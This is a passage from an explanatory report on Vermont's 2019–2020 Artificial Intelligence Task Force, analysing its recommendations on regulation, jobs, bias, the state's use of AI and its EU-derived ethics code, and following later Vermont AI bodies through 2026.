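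Duncan's proposal partly answers Lyall's objection that it was too soon to identify the risks. Lawmakers don't need a list of harms to pass a liability rule, because courts can apply it to whatever harm occurs. A disclosure rule would help produce such a list. Cina's own point that unethical users would not report themselves also supports Duncan's proposal, since more discussion would not get them to report. A legal duty to disclose might not either, but the state could at least penalize a company it caught hiding something.

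The proposal would have been hard to write into law, though. A company can disclose where its data came from, but it may not know what biases the data contains, and a small firm that licenses data from others may have no way to find out. It is also difficult to prove that a program caused a particular injustice. Laws on negligence and discrimination already covered some of these cases.

Delay also had a drawback, because the legislature was already behind on some uses of AI. Cina described the Task Force as a chance to "get ahead of the curve," but VTDigger noted that the marketing company Faraday was already seven years old and that Vermont farms had used milking robots for about a decade.

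The members' position is consistent if they expected the permanent commission to work out the later rules. But the legislature might not create the commission, and then their decision to wait would lead to no action.

No recorded vote, dissent or minority statement has been found. The final report's reference to a majority suggests that some members did not expect more regulation to be necessary, or were unsure, but it is not clear who they were. Bonette's item includes a photograph of seven members, one short of a majority, at the meeting on 10 January 2020, but others may have attended without being in the picture.

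### Jobs and inequality

The members expected AI to change the tasks people do at work. Wshah, for example, told VTDigger that organizing and identifying road signs by hand used to take hours, while his project's software does it in seconds. Somebody still has to drive the van and replace damaged signs, so the job of looking after road signs remains, but with much less office work.

The members recommended retraining to help workers adjust. Bonette's summary of the final report lists better education and workforce programs on AI, with a role for Vermont's colleges and universities.

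Retraining helps when work shifts to different tasks, because workers can learn the new ones. It helps less if employers need fewer people overall. It also doesn't determine who gets the money that a machine saves, one subject of Seguino's testimony. The usual tools for distributing that money are taxes and income support, which the members said were beyond their competence.

The members had some grounds for not proposing a tax. Most were engineers, officials or academics, none of whom worked as an economist, and the legislature has its own committees on taxation. A tax proposal might also have drawn attention away from the rest of the final report. But the members could have listed questions for the tax committees to study. Task Force member Jill Charbonneau, president of the Vermont branch of the AFL-CIO union federation, may have wanted more, although no statement of Charbonneau's views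 on this has surfaced.

### Privacy, bias and policing

When the Task Force was finishing its work, the best-known failures of AI had happened outside Vermont. VTDigger described a hiring program that picked mostly male applicants and facial recognition software that misidentified people with darker skin more often than those with lighter skin.

A hiring program can become biased without anyone intending it. Developers typically train such a program on records of past applicants, and if the company mostly hired men, the program learns to give higher ratings to applicants who resemble them. Removing the applicants' sex from the records may not help, because a sports team or the name of a college can reveal it.

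Police in New York City had faced criticism for "predictive policing," in which software uses data about neighborhoods to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers record more offenses where they spend more time. If those records go back into the software, they can appear to confirm its predictions, and it will suggest sending still more officers to the same streets. Crime in a neighborhood with few patrols may never enter the data.

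The members addressed these risks mainly through the code of ethics, which includes requirements on privacy and non-discrimination, and through a proposed commission that could study the risks further. The police-surveillance laws that a witness had described would have been a more definite remedy.

Later in 2020, the legislature barred police from using facial recognition without its approval. Lawmakers wrote this narrow rule for one risky use without a permanent commission and without settling how to regulate AI as a whole.

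### AI in state government

The members found few uses of AI in Vermont's government and did not have time to identify where it would be most useful. The Joint Fiscal Office, which analyzes budgets for the legislature, told them it was too early to estimate what such uses would cost.

That answer was reasonable, since nobody can estimate the cost of a system before it has been described. But the members could have asked about a specific case, such as the road-sign tool. The state could have compared the price of the software, plus the cost of checking its mistakes, with the staff time it saved. That example would have shown legislators what to ask about the next proposal.

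The members made surprisingly little progress here, given that four state officials sat on the Task Force, including Combs, the chief technology officer. Lack of time may explain this. The members had organized their research around sectors of the economy, and state agencies do work in nearly all of them.

Santos was concerned that agencies might end up with conflicting rules if each made its own policy, and told StateScoop that "AI is crosscutting." A health agency, for instance, might delete data after a year while a transportation agency that shared the same contractor kept everything. The final report supported responsible use of AI by state and local agencies but left most of the details to the future commission.

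Vermont has since adopted a more systematic method. Under current law, as posted on the Legislature's website, the Agency of Digital Services keeps an inventory of the state's automated decision systems. A separate division reviews the inventory for systems that affect residents' legal rights or expose the state to liability.

### The code of ethics

The members condensed their code from the European Union's ethics guidelines of April 2019. It contains:

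- five rights: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality, and citizens' rights such as the right to vote
- four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people should be able to find out how a system reaches its decisions
- seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability

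The rights give the reasons for the code, the principles turn those rights into general aims, and the requirements describe what a developer or user of AI should do. For example, respect for individual freedom leads to the principle of human autonomy, and then to the requirement that a person can oversee and overrule the system.

Borrowing from Europe saved the members a lot of work and gave them a text that specialists had already debated in public. It also spared companies selling in both Vermont and Europe from facing two unrelated sets of principles. But little in the code is specific to Vermont, and a dairy farmer or town clerk would have trouble working out what "explicability" requires of them.

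The principles can also conflict. A town might prevent some harm by putting cameras with facial recognition on every street, but its residents would lose privacy and some of their freedom. The code does not rank the principles, so two people could accept all of them and still disagree about the cameras.

The code has no enforcement mechanism, so companies could have ignored it without penalty, and careless companies are the most likely to do so. The members intended the code as guidance for legislators and businesses, and wanted the permanent commission to keep revising it. Legislators could have used it as a checklist for bills, and agencies could have written parts of it into contracts.

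The State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Council's later *State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2023) is narrower but stricter. It sets minimum requirements for AI systems that the state itself uses and requires more scrutiny of those that have a direct impact. The Task Force could similarly have asked the state to bind its own agencies first, which would have placed little burden on private companies and shown whether the principles worked in practice.

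### The permanent commission and the other proposals

The members wanted the commission to be independent and to continue the Task Force's work without an end date. It would advise the legislature, propose policies and laws, support the development of AI in Vermont and maintain the code of ethics. Santos described it to StateScoop as a place for officials and the public to bring ideas, questions and concerns.

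Independence mattered because the commission would have to comment on the state's use of AI. An office inside an agency may hesitate to criticize a system that the agency's head has just bought. But an independent commission would need its own staff and budget, which an office could borrow from its agency. The members knew this difficulty well because the Task Force had depended on the Agency of Commerce for its staff.

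The commission would have had two jobs that could conflict: promoting an AI industry and warning about its dangers. One advantage of combining them was that the same people would have to consider both the benefits and the risks of a proposal. But if the commission came to measure its success by the number of new companies, it might have been slow to recommend rules those companies disliked. As an advisory body, it would also have shared the Task Force's problem of relying on volunteers to learn about misuse.

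A House bill to create the commission and adopt a code of ethics went to the Committee on Energy and Technology on 11 February 2020. LegiScan's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Commission and code of ethics* (2020) lists one sponsor and no further action. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the session a month later and probably hurt the bill's chances, but with only one sponsor it may well have failed anyway.

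The members also recommended grants and competitions for small businesses, school programs on AI, and more public education about its benefits and risks. A second bill covered the economic incentives. According to LegiScan's *An act relating to economic incentive recommendations of the Artificial Intelligence Task* (2020), the House moved the bill from the energy committee to the commerce committee on 13 February, where it also died.

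The members addressed every subject that Act 137 assigned them, but unevenly. Their proposals for grants and competitions were specific enough for a legislator to put into a bill within weeks. They gave a clear answer on regulation for the present, but left the harder question of what to regulate later to the commission. They offered the least on state government, although the legislature could have acted most easily there.

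### What followed

In 2022, the legislature passed Act 132, which created a Division of Artificial Intelligence within the Agency of Digital Services, along with a council to advise the division. The Task Force had wanted an independent body with a wider remit, but the division and the council deal mainly with the state's own AI. Combs is the only former Task Force member known to have joined the council. According to the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025), the division began with a single position. The council asked to continue for at least several years and to share good practice with people outside government. It did not recommend where to place any power to regulate AI, but said it would need to be more separate from state agencies if Vermont created a regulator for emerging technology.

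Governor Phil Scott created a new body, the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Economic Task Force, by executive order on 18 May 2026. Vermont Business Magazine's *Governor Scott establishes Vermont AI Economic Taskforce* describes working groups on economic growth, small businesses and community resilience, and an AI readiness framework due by the end of the year. The University of Vermont has since announced Kirk Dombrowski's appointment in *UVM’s Kirk Dombrowski Named to Vermont's AI Taskforce*. The new group's first job was to find up to five ways for state government to use AI, which the earlier Task Force had not had time to do. Weinstein's *A new body will recommend how state government and Vermont businesses could* (2026) reports that it had 90 days, until mid-August. It is unclear whether the group met that deadline.
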